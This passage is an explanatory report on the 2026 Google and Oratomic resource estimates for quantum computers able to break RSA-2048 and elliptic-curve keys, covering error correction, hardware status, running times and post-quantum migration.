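# The 2026 Google and Oratomic papers on code-breaking quantum computers

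## Which encryption is at risk and how the size of a code-breaking quantum computer is estimated

A code-breaking quantum computer, which specialists call a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography now used on the internet. Nobody has built one. On 30 and 31 March 2026, two teams published separate estimates of how large it would have to be, and both concluded that it could be far smaller than earlier researchers had thought.

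*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) came from Google Quantum AI, with co-authors at Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation. The team estimated that fewer than half a million qubits (the units of information in a quantum computer) could break elliptic-curve keys, a common type, in minutes if the qubits were superconducting circuits of the kind Google makes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came from Oratomic, a start-up with close ties to Caltech. It describes a much smaller and much slower machine whose qubits are single atoms held by laser beams. The two papers have no author in common, though press coverage in April often confused them and sometimes described them as one joint paper. Cain and colleagues did take the length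 of the elliptic-curve computation from Google's paper, so their running times for those keys depend on Google's estimate.

The main events of the two weeks were these:

- 24 March: Google Quantum AI, until then a builder of superconducting machines, takes up atoms as well. Neven (2026), in *Building superconducting and neutral atom quantum computers*, announces the new programme.
- 25 March: Google sets 2029 as its target for moving to cryptography that resists quantum attack, a date that SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) reports the same day.
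- 30 March: The Cryptology ePrint Archive, a public repository of cryptography papers, receives the paper by Babbush and colleagues.
- 31 March: Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, present the result on Google's research blog. The Oratomic paper bears this date too, and the company goes public with its plans, as The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026) records.
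- 7 April: Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, publishes a post citing Google's result. sysdesign-wiki's notes (2026) on Google's blog post give the date.

Google announced the 2029 deadline five days before either paper came out, although EFF, the American digital-rights group, wrote in April that Google had proposed it because of the two papers. Google's managers presumably knew of their own laboratory's result by then, and the post that set the deadline, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, lists new estimates for factoring among its reasons. So EFF may be right about Google's own paper, but the post doesn't mention Oratomic.

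### The keys at risk

In public-key cryptography, each party holds a public key and a private key. An ordinary computer can easily compute the public key from the private key, but as far as anyone knows, it can't feasibly do the reverse.

Such keys are used to agree on a secret and to sign messages. When a browser contacts a bank, the two machines share no secret beforehand, and anyone along the line can listen in. By exchanging public values, they arrive at a number that the listener cannot work out, and they use it as the key of a fast conventional cipher for the rest of the connection. To sign a message, the holder of a private key attaches a number that only this key could have produced, and anyone with the public key can check it. Phones use signatures to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer, and the Bitcoin network uses them to confirm that a payment came from the owner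 of the coins.

Most public-key cryptography uses either RSA or elliptic curves. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An RSA-2048 public key contains a 2,048-bit number (about 617 decimal digits) that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which here means working out the private key from the public key. The private key is a whole number, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. ECC-256, which uses 256-bit keys, includes the curves P-256, common on the web, and secp256k1, used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. Babbush and colleagues list what else depends on elliptic curves: encrypted web connections and messaging, software and firmware updates, electronic passports, passwordless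 logins, remote access to cloud servers, and the records that translate domain names into addresses.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. It could compute a private key from the public key alone. Anyone with such a machine could read conversations that began with an RSA or elliptic-curve key exchange and forge signatures.

"Efficiently" here means that the work grows as a modest power of the key length. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, calculated that moving from 2,048-bit to 4,096-bit RSA keys would raise the number of resource-intensive operations from 6.5 billion to 40 billion, and the number of error-corrected qubits from about 1,400 to about 2,700. The same change makes an already impossible task astronomically harder for an ordinary computer, but Shor's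 algorithm would need only about six times as much time and twice as much memory. Longer RSA keys therefore aren't generally proposed as the remedy.

Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share one secret key, is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, a company post from May 2025, describes it as not affected. Shor's algorithm exploits the mathematical relation between a public key and a private key, and a symmetric cipher has no public key. An attacker could still use Grover's algorithm, a general quantum search method, but its speed-up is only quadratic, as Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* notes in the related case of hash functions. Grover's algorithm would reduce a search through 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys to roughly 2<sup>64</sup> steps. At one step per microsecond, which is far faster than any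 of the designs discussed below could run, those steps would take more than half a million years. Doubling the key length to 256 bits would remove even this theoretical risk by raising the search to roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

### Replacements, and traffic recorded today

Post-quantum cryptography, the remedy for RSA and elliptic curves, runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for proposals in 2016 and published three standards in 2024, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. ML-KEM is used to agree on a secret. One side uses the other's public key to encrypt a new random key, which only the holder of the private key can recover. ML-DSA is used for signing. The security of both depends on problems about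 lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm, quantum or ordinary. Their security is expected rather than proven, as was always true of RSA, which has relied since the 1970s on nobody finding a fast way to factor large numbers.

Encryption and signatures differ in how soon they need the replacement. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a code-breaking quantum computer exists. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (Google writes "store now, decrypt later"). A medical file that has to stay private for fifteen years is already exposed if the machine arrives in ten. Signatures don't carry this risk, because a forger needs a working machine at the time of the forgery, and a login that a server accepted in 2026 can't be faked afterwards. But Google pointed out that signature keys tend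 to stay in use longer than encryption keys, that many different systems depend on them, and that manufacturers fix some of them in hardware. They therefore take longer to replace, and a single broken one is worth more to an attacker with limited time on a quantum computer.

How urgent this is depends on when Q-Day comes, the day a code-breaking quantum computer first works. Craig Costello, a cryptographer at Queensland University of Technology, describes progress toward it on two fronts, with engineers building larger quantum computers and theorists reducing the size an attack requires. The March papers are theoretical advances. Neither team broke a real key or built a new machine.

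### How to read a resource estimate

A resource estimate calculates how many qubits, operations and hours a quantum computation would need on hardware with stated properties. The result depends heavily on those properties, most importantly the error rate. Researchers commonly assume that a physical qubit, meaning one atom or one superconducting circuit, goes wrong about once in a thousand operations. An attack on a key takes at least tens of millions of operations in sequence, so without protection against errors it would fail almost immediately.

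Error correction protects the computation by spreading each reliable logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of physical qubits are still consistent, without reading out the data they hold. An ordinary computer program, the decoder, infers from the pattern of failed checks which physical qubits went wrong. One round of checks, called an error-correction cycle, takes about a microsecond on superconducting chips; the Oratomic design assumes a millisecond. Theorists showed in 1995 and 1996 that error correction works as long as the physical error rate stays below a certain threshold.

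The best-understood scheme is the surface code. It arranges the physical qubits in a flat grid and needs links only between neighbours, which suits a chip, but it uses physical qubits inefficiently. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic requirement as 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit, where *d*, the code's distance, is the number of physical errors that must coincide before they can damage the data unnoticed. Increasing *d* makes such damage exponentially rarer, while the number of physical qubits grows with the square of *d*.

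Gidney's calculation for RSA-2048 shows how an estimator chooses the distance. One run of the computation uses up to 1,600 logical qubits for about 12 hours. At one cycle per microsecond, there are about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> chances for a logical qubit to fail. If the probability of failure is 10<sup>−15</sup> each time, about 93 per cent of runs finish without an error. That is good enough, because the attacker can repeat a failed run. Reaching that reliability requires a distance of 25. Each active logical qubit then occupies 1,352 physical qubits, including some working space around it, while each idle one is stored more densely and occupies 430. The whole machine needs just under 900,000 physical qubits, which Gidney reported as a million to leave some margin.

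High-rate codes store many logical qubits in one block of physical qubits, so each logical qubit needs far fewer physical ones. Cain and colleagues put the rate of earlier designs with small blocks at around 4 per cent, or 25 physical qubits for every logical one, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for a surface code of distance 25. However, the checks in high-rate codes join qubits that lie far apart. On a chip, each such link is an extra wire that has to cross others. A neutral-atom computer can move one atom to another instead, which is why high-rate codes are so often paired with neutral atoms. High-rate codes also make it harder to operate on a single logical qubit, because it shares a block with many others.

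Researchers measure the length of a quantum computation by counting its Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two other bits are both 1. They count this gate because arithmetic on a quantum computer consists largely of long chains of it, and because each one uses up specially prepared quantum states that the machine must first make and purify. With error-correcting codes, many simpler operations take few resources.

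One version of Google's computation for ECC-256 needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The control system limits the speed, because it takes about 10 microseconds to read a measurement and choose the next step. Babbush and colleagues add 5 microseconds for overhead, so each gate takes 15 microseconds and the whole computation about 23 minutes. On a mid-sized version of the Oratomic machine, a cycle lasts a millisecond and a gate takes about 250 cycles, so each gate takes about a quarter of a second and the same 90 million gates take about 264 days. The slower cycle accounts for a factor of 1,000 in the difference, and the extra cycles per gate account for another factor of about 17.

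The number of physical qubits determines whether the machine can hold the computation, but it appears in neither of these multiplications. Extra qubits can still save time indirectly by letting the machine carry out several gates in parallel, and most published designs allow some trade-off between qubits and time. A complete estimate therefore needs both a qubit count and a running time.

### RSA-2048: from 20 million qubits to 100,000

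RSA-2048 is the traditional benchmark for these estimates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists the earlier ones: 6.5 billion physical qubits in 2009, 620 million in 2010, a billion in 2012, 230 million in 2017 and 170 million in early 2019. The estimates rise and fall because the assumptions changed. The 2009 figure, for instance, was based on twice the usual error rate and a cycle of 49 microseconds. Three later estimates are easier to compare because they are all based on an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a cycle of one microsecond and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds.

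| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Links between qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Nearest neighbours on a flat grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Nearest neighbours on a flat grid |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Up to ten per qubit, some of them long |

The drop between 2019 and 2025 came entirely from better methods, not better hardware. In 2024, three French cryptographers, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, found how to factor with far fewer logical qubits by working with approximate numbers, but their method needed about a thousand times as many operations. Gidney reduced that increase to roughly a factor of two, and added the denser storage for idle qubits and a more efficient way of preparing the special states for Toffoli gates.

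Measured in qubit-days (the number of qubits multiplied by the days they run), the total effort to break each key fell by only about a quarter, from about 6 million in the 2019 design to about 4.5 million in the 2025 design. Gidney found a way to spread the work over more time on a much smaller machine. The older method could not do this, and even its smallest version needed 16 million qubits for six days. The size of the machine is probably a better guide to when an attack becomes possible, because an attacker can wait a week for a result but must first have a large enough machine.

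Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten, to about a hundred thousand, under the same assumptions. Nine months later Webster and colleagues, at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, published an estimate of that size. The two claims are compatible because their Pinnacle design keeps the usual error rate and timings but drops the restriction that qubits interact only with their neighbours, which allows it to use high-rate codes.

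Researchers disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, object that nobody has demonstrated a superconducting chip with such dense wiring, and that the codes still lack thorough simulations and fast decoders. They think half a million simply connected qubits are a more likely engineering path than a hundred thousand intricately connected ones. Google builds the simpler type of chip, so its researchers have a stake in the answer, but other groups can test their point about missing decoders. High-rate codes alone did not make a small neutral-atom machine practical, because Pinnacle's low figure also depends on a fast cycle. Webster and colleagues calculate that with a one-millisecond cycle, which is typical of atoms, and the same error rate, a month-long attack would take 9.5 million qubits.

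All of these estimates are less certain than they appear. Gidney and Ekerå described their own as ballpark figures with large systemic uncertainties. Existing machines also have far fewer qubits than the estimates require. In May 2025, Google said that quantum computers with suitable error rates had between 100 and 1,000 qubits.

### Why elliptic-curve keys need a smaller machine

An ECC-256 key is an eighth as long as an RSA-2048 key but gives comparable protection against ordinary computers. Mathematicians have found factoring methods much better than trial and error, so RSA users have had to lengthen their keys. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for well-chosen elliptic curves, so short keys have remained safe. Short keys made elliptic curves attractive for phones, smart cards and blockchains, but they are a weakness against Shor's algorithm, which works against both systems and needs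 fewer resources to break shorter keys.

Early estimates did not make this weakness clear. A single step of arithmetic on a curve takes more computation than a multiplication in RSA, and far fewer researchers had worked on making it efficient. In Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 comparison, breaking the 256-bit curve took fewer logical qubits than breaking RSA-2048 (about 2,300 against 6,200) but far more Toffoli gates (some 130 billion against 2.7 billion). On those figures, RSA would have been easier to break, at least in total effort. Later work cut the elliptic-curve count to about 200 million gates, and Google's team has now reduced it to 90 million or fewer.

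Breaking ECC-256 takes about 1,200 logical qubits, slightly fewer than the roughly 1,400 in the 2025 estimate for RSA-2048, but the computation is about seventy times shorter. A shorter computation has fewer chances for error, so each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits. A superconducting machine would therefore need fewer than half a million physical qubits to break ECC-256, while the same kind of machine would need close to a million for RSA-2048.

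## Google's estimate: elliptic-curve keys broken in minutes with under 500,000 qubits

The estimate of under 500,000 qubits takes up only a few pages of the paper by Babbush and colleagues, and most of the rest is about cryptocurrencies. Seven of the nine authors work at Google Quantum AI, one of them also at Berkeley. The other two are Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. The team wanted to establish how small a machine could break secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, and how quickly. They then worked out which coins a thief with such a machine could take, and what owners and governments might do beforehand. They also meant the paper as a wake-up call to other quantum researchers, who they think enjoy the prestige of improving code-breaking algorithms but avoid talking about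 the consequences.

### Fewer qubits and fewer gates together

The team worked out two versions of the computation, each of which breaks a single key. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, so it uses about a fifth more qubits to save about a fifth of the time. The best earlier designs that Babbush and colleagues cite had either a low qubit count or a low gate count, but not both.

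| Design for ECC-256 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | Under 500,000, superconducting |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | Under 500,000, superconducting |
| Litinski | More than 2,200 | About 200 million | About 9 million, photonic |
| Chevignard and colleagues | About 1,100 | More than 100 billion | No total, but "very large" |

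Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, whose factoring method Gidney adapted for RSA, designed their elliptic-curve computation to use as few logical qubits as possible. Babbush and colleagues put the total at 1,100, while *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives 1,193. Either way, the design saves at most a hundred logical qubits over Google's smaller version and needs more than a thousand times as many gates. At Google's assumed speed of 15 microseconds per gate, 100 billion gates would take two and a half weeks, and the true gate count is probably much higher. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) count an average of 22 separate runs of about 550 billion gates each, which would take nearly six years at the same speed.

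Such a machine would not be small either, because each logical qubit would need more physical qubits to last for months, which would cancel much of the saving.

Daniel Litinski's design had the opposite weakness. It could break a single key with about 200 million Toffoli gates, but it needed more than twice as many logical qubits as Chevignard's design. The title of his paper gives a figure of 50 million gates per key, which is an average for an attacker who breaks many keys together and shares some of the work between them.

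To compare designs that trade qubits against gates, researchers multiply the two numbers. The product is roughly the number of chances for an error to spoil the computation, so it determines how much error correction the machine needs. Both of Google's versions come to about 100 billion, Litinski's to at least 440 billion, and Chevignard's to more than 100 trillion. Google's versions therefore need less error correction for each logical qubit, and they also have few logical qubits to protect. Together, these brought the physical machine below half a million qubits.

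Babbush and colleagues describe the improvement over the most efficient earlier work as roughly tenfold. The rounded figures in their paper show only that it is at least fourfold, because the paper doesn't give Litinski's exact qubit count. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a start-up building neutral-atom computers, accepted the tenfold figure and called the reduction "hugely significant" in Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever*.

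The comparison of physical qubits is less exact because Litinski's figure of nine million was for a photonic machine, which computes with particles of light. Some of the nearly twentyfold reduction to half a million may come from the difference in hardware. Other earlier estimates were higher still. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, cites a 2022 calculation by Webber and colleagues that breaking the curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits.

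### What the hardware has to do

To convert its logical-qubit count into physical qubits, Google's team made the same assumptions Gidney made for RSA in 2025: one error per thousand physical operations, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its four nearest neighbours, an error-correction cycle of one microsecond, and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds.

Babbush and colleagues describe this as a scaled-up version of processors Google has already demonstrated. That description is fair for a single chip, but nobody has shown that the error rate stays at one in a thousand across hundreds of thousands of qubits.

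The total also depends on how tightly the machine can pack its logical qubits. Dividing half a million physical qubits among 1,200 logical ones leaves about 420 for each. In Gidney's RSA design, a logical qubit took up 1,352 physical qubits when in use and 430 when idle. If Google's machine is similar, most of its logical qubits must be in dense storage most of the time. Babbush and colleagues rely on such storage, in which groups of logical qubits share extra checks so that each can occupy a smaller patch of the grid. But they don't give a detailed layout for the physical total, and Google's zero-knowledge proof supports only the logical figures, so outsiders have less information for checking the half-million estimate.

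### Eighteen minutes, or nine

The faster version uses 70 million gates. At 15 microseconds per gate (1.5 times the 10-microsecond reaction time), it takes 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The other version takes 23 minutes.

The estimated runtime depends on the control system's reaction time, because the gates form a long chain in which each step has to wait for that system. A faster chip wouldn't help if the decoder couldn't keep up. If the control system needed 20 microseconds to react and the overhead grew in proportion, the runtime would rise from 18 minutes to 35.

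The paper also gives shorter times of 9 and 12 minutes, which an attacker could reach by running about half of the computation in advance. That half depends only on the curve and its fixed starting point, which are public and the same for every user. The attacker would then hold the machine in what Babbush and colleagues call a "primed" state and run the other half once a target's public key appeared. The half-finished result exists only as a quantum state, so the machine would have to keep correcting errors while it waited.

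The machine works for 18 minutes on each key, but it does part of that work in advance, so it breaks a key nine minutes after the key is revealed. That delay matters for Bitcoin because a payment waits about ten minutes on average before the network records it. The advance work would not help someone working through a list of old keys, because the machine would still break only about 80 keys a day.

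Babbush and colleagues say that a machine with twice as many qubits could run their algorithm in half the time, and that eleven primed machines working on one key would be 6.5 times as fast as one. The eleven machines would cut the time from nine minutes to less than a minute and a half, but would need more than five million qubits in total. They concentrated on the smallest machine because somebody is likely to build that one first.

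### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

All of these times are for hardware with a cycle of about a microsecond, which Babbush and colleagues call fast-clock. This includes superconducting circuits, photonic machines and silicon chips that store each qubit in an electron's spin. Machines that use neutral atoms or trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields) are slow-clock, and their basic operations take about a hundred to a thousand times as long.

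A slow-clock machine could make up some of the difference with extra qubits, but it would need a great many, mainly to produce the specially prepared "magic states" that Toffoli gates use up. To run 70 million gates in nine minutes, a computer would have to produce about half a million magic states per second. This estimate is on the high side, since a primed machine would have only half of the gates left to run. Making each state takes 50,000 qubit-cycles (for example, 500 qubits working for 100 cycles), so the whole supply takes 25 billion qubit-cycles per second.

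With a one-microsecond cycle, 25,000 qubits can do this, a twentieth of the number in Google's proposed superconducting machine. With a 100-microsecond cycle, which Babbush and colleagues take as the lower limit for slow-clock hardware, it would take 2.5 million qubits, five times as many as in Google's entire machine. With the one-millisecond cycle in Oratomic's design, the same calculation gives 25 million.

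So a fast-clock machine large enough to break a key could probably do it in minutes, while the first slow-clock machines would need days or longer. For example, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) cites a published design for a trapped-ion computer with 20,000 qubits that would take an estimated 26 days to break a 256-bit curve. Babbush and colleagues add that someone may yet find a more efficient way to make magic states on slow-clock hardware, which would narrow the gap.

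The difference in speed matters most for cryptocurrencies, because only a fast machine could intercept a payment on its way to the blockchain. It matters much less for a key that a manufacturer uses for ten years to sign software updates, since a month-long attack would break that too. Babbush and colleagues do not predict which type of machine will come first. Superconducting machines may prove hard to scale up, and machines that use atoms or ions may overtake them.

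### Simple wiring or fewer qubits

Google's team estimates that a superconducting machine could break ECC-256 with closer to 100,000 physical qubits if it used the high-rate codes that IBM favours, and with fewer still if it were built like Iceberg Quantum's Pinnacle design. The team kept to half a million because those codes require linking each qubit to seven or ten others, some of them far away on the chip.

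Part of their objection is that a chip with more complicated wiring is harder to make with a low error rate, and if the error rate rises, the code needs more qubits. But making five times as many simpler qubits is also difficult. A company would have to cool, wire and control half a million qubits, and nobody has done that with even one per cent of that number.

IBM is pursuing the other approach and plans to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant computer that uses a high-rate code, in 2029. In August IBM (2026) announced that it had joined two refrigeration modules and cooled them together to below 15 millikelvin. Each has up to 12 times as much space for wiring as the company's most widely used systems, and IBM intends to link hundreds of chips inside such modules. Rojas (2026) recounts in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that IBM had also built Loon, an experimental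 processor that the company said contained all the key components for fault tolerance. Babbush and colleagues knew of IBM's plans but wrote in April that nobody had demonstrated the seven-link wiring in a superconducting device.

Harry Zhou, a physicist at MIT, told Physics World that it was "not completely out of the question" for superconducting machines to use high-rate codes, but he was thinking more than ten years ahead. If IBM delivers Starling on time, Zhou's timescale will prove too long, and half a million qubits will seem a cautious estimate even for superconducting hardware.

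### Superconducting machines in late 2026

Existing superconducting machines are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the one in Google's estimate. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, so it would take nearly 5,000 of them to supply half a million. IBM's Nighthawk r2, introduced in September, has 120 qubits, and its older Condor has 1,121. Demanding experiments also tend to use only some of a chip's qubits. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports an experiment that used 61 of the 120 qubits on Nighthawk r2.

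In November IBM (2026) announced a 520-qubit successor, Nighthawk r3, and said it would link two of them in 2027 to make a system with more than 1,000 qubits. Starling is to follow in 2029 with about 200 logical qubits and the capacity for 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Even if IBM keeps to this schedule, Starling could not run Google's attack, because it would have only a sixth of the logical qubits the attack needs. It could run a computation about as long as Google's if its operations are comparable to Toffoli gates.

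Babbush and colleagues warn against extrapolating from qubit counts. They expect progress to come in jumps, as builders solve particular problems such as linking chips together, and they think a company that had solved all of them could quickly build larger machines. For the same reason, they doubt that breaking a small key would give much warning, since a 256-bit key might be broken soon after the first 32-bit one.

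Existing chips come closer to the other assumptions. IBM says its Nighthawk r2 chip has a square grid of qubits with 218 connections between neighbours, which is the layout Google assumes. Error rates are a little too high. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on another IBM chip and could reproduce its results in simulation by assuming that two-qubit operations fail 0.18 per cent of the time. That is nearly twice the rate Google assumes, even though the researchers had chosen qubits with low error rates.

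The number of logical qubits is harder to establish because people use the term loosely. In December, Rojas described an earlier version of the same IBM experiment as a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits, but the machine detected errors without correcting them. In the later version, Martiel and colleagues used 64 qubits for the computation and only 12 more to check for errors. They threw away every run in which a check failed, keeping about one in 2,600. The remaining runs behaved as if the error rate were ten times lower, which is a useful gain for a computation with a few thousand gates. But a computation with 70 million gates would almost never finish without a failed check, and the researchers say that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

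Rojas also wrote that no supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time. By then, other researchers had calculated the exact probabilities for the 70-qubit version on ordinary computers, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). Martiel and colleagues report that this took about 159 hours of graphics processor time. They then changed the layout of their circuit to rule out that shortcut.

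Genuine error correction on superconducting chips is at an earlier stage. *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026) reports one demonstration and cites a 2026 experiment in *Nature Physics* that joined two logical qubits, a basic step in computing with them. Each logical qubit had a distance of three, enough to correct a single error, and used a code that protects against only one of the two kinds of error that affect qubits. Gidney's RSA machine would need a distance of 25 and protection against both kinds. Slow-clock machines have produced the largest numbers of logical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* lists 48 on Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer Helios and up to 96 in a neutral-atom system at Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra.

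Google's main hardware result of the autumn was a test of a less resource-intensive way to make magic states. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) started with a small, unreliable state and gradually improved it while checking for errors. They reduced the error rate by a factor of 40, to about one in ten thousand, and kept 8 per cent of their attempts. Rojas (2026), in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*, reports that the experiment used 54 of Willow's qubits and that *Science* published the work on 15 October 2026. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) present it in Google's announcement, *Bringing the magic*, as breaking open a bottleneck.

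The method works on a real chip, which matters because efficient estimates depend on making magic states with few resources. But the experiment's error rate of one in ten thousand is still far too high for breaking keys. Each Toffoli gate uses at least one magic state, so a computation with 70 million Toffoli gates needs an error rate well below one in 70 million, which is thousands of times lower.

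### Later estimates for superconducting machines

Babbush and colleagues expected their estimates to fall further, because researchers had worked much less on breaking elliptic curves than on breaking RSA. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent group openly published a construction in June 2026 with resource requirements comparable to Google's for the most demanding part of the computation. This made the logical resource estimates more credible, since readers no longer had to rely on Google's proof alone.

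By November, Häner and colleagues had reduced the total to about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, according to Guang and colleagues. That is as many logical qubits as Google's faster version uses, but little more than half the gates. These figures are for a single attempt, which Häner and colleagues estimate would succeed about 86 per cent of the time, so an attacker would sometimes have to repeat it.

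Guang and colleagues then considered splitting the work into many shorter runs. Their best design has 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. A shorter run has fewer chances to fail, so the hardware could be less reliable, but the attacker would have to run about 1.2 billion gates in total. These figures are for logical qubits and gates, so they don't directly change Google's estimate of half a million physical qubits.

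The lowest physical-qubit totals for superconducting hardware assume a different kind of qubit, the cat qubit. Engineers design cat qubits so that one of the two kinds of error is extremely rare and a simpler code can deal with the other. In 2023 Gouzien and colleagues estimated that 126,133 cat qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in nine hours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, from October 2026, gives a total of 22,593 for breaking RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. That is less than a twentieth of Google's total, even though RSA-2048 takes a longer computation than ECC-256. Most of the difference probably comes from the assumed hardware, so the figure depends on whether engineers can make large numbers of cat qubits that suppress errors as well as the design requires.

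## Oratomic's estimate: 10,000 atoms, and how long the computation would take

Oratomic, based in Pasadena, aims to build a large error-corrected quantum computer by the end of the decade, and its paper is also the scientific case for the company. All nine authors own shares in Oratomic, where six work full-time and three part-time. Dolev Bluvstein, the chief executive, and Manuel Endres of Caltech are experimenters who work with trapped atoms, while John Preskill has worked on the theory of error correction for decades. In the launch announcement carried by The Quantum Insider, Bluvstein said the founders had all thought commercially useful quantum computers were far away until this research changed their minds.

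Cain and colleagues took existing computations for breaking keys, Google's for ECC-256 and Gidney's for RSA-2048, and estimated how few atoms could run them. Nearly all of the reduction in size comes from better error correction.

### A machine with four zones

A neutral-atom computer holds each atom in an optical tweezer, a laser beam focused tightly enough to trap a single atom. When the beam moves, the atom moves with it. To make two atoms interact, the machine brings them together and fires another laser, which briefly puts them into a highly excited state in which neighbouring atoms strongly affect each other. The pulse lasts about 200 nanoseconds, but the pause before the next one is at least a thousand times as long because the machine has to rearrange its atoms.

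The Oratomic design divides the atoms among four zones. Most of them sit in the memory zone, which stores the logical qubits that the computation isn't using. The machine transfers a few logical qubits at a time to the processor zone, works on them and transfers them back. The operation zone contains spare atoms that help to read, write and change logical qubits. The resource zone produces magic states. A reservoir also supplies fresh atoms to replace any that escape from their traps.

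The memory uses a high-rate code that stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, a rate of 28 per cent, which Cain and colleagues round to 30. They found this code and several related ones with a computer search assisted by a large language model.

Cain and colleagues compute on smaller blocks in a separate processor, although computing directly in the memory would be simpler. Each operation on a high-rate block needs a specially designed set of helper atoms, and checking that such a set is safe against errors takes too much computing power when the block is large. For the smaller blocks, they could design the helper sets and estimate their size. They describe the result as an existence proof that may not be the most efficient arrangement.

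The design uses many different sets of helper atoms, depending on which logical qubits take part in an operation. On a chip, each set would need its own circuits and wires. An atomic machine can keep rearranging the same one or two thousand atoms, so it only needs enough for the largest set. But an ordinary computer has to work out the next arrangement while the quantum computation is running.

### Three atoms, five atoms or ten

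Press reports gave different figures for the number of atoms per logical qubit. TIME reported that the design needs just three (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*), while Caltech announced "five or so". Both figures are for the memory alone. The memory uses 4,350 atoms to hold data, or about 3.6 per logical qubit. It also needs 1,563 atoms for error checks, which raises the figure to 4.8.

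The other zones roughly double it again:

| Zone | Atoms in the smallest design | Atoms in the balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5,913 | 5,913 |
| Processor | 367 | 1,609 |
| Resource states | 2,565 | 2,565 |
| Operations | 894 | 1,874 |
| Total | 9,739 | 11,961 |

The whole machine therefore needs between eight and ten atoms per logical qubit, still far fewer than the about 420 physical qubits that Google's superconducting design needs. TIME's figure of three atoms is too low for the whole machine and could mislead readers into thinking that it almost existed. Multiplying three by the 1,200 logical qubits in Google's computation gives 3,600 atoms, fewer than Endres's group had already trapped.

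The totals leave out the reservoir, which makes them a little low. They also depend on using the same check atoms for both of the code's types of check, which the machine performs one after the other.

### Atoms against time

Cain and colleagues present three kinds of design, which they call space-efficient, balanced and time-efficient. The smallest machine and the shortest running time belong to different designs:

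| Key | Design | Atoms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC-256 | Space-efficient | 9,739 | Almost 3 years |
| ECC-256 | Balanced | 11,961 | About 264 days |
| ECC-256 | Time-efficient | About 19,000 | About 52 days |
| ECC-256 | Time-efficient | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| RSA-2048 | Space-efficient | 11,033 | About 120 years |
| RSA-2048 | Balanced | 13,255 | About 27 years |
| RSA-2048 | Time-efficient | About 102,000 | 97 days |

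The 10,000-atom machine in the paper's title would take almost three years to break a single elliptic-curve key. The abstract doesn't give that running time. It says that 26,000 atoms could break a key in "just a few days", but the body of the paper gives 10 days.

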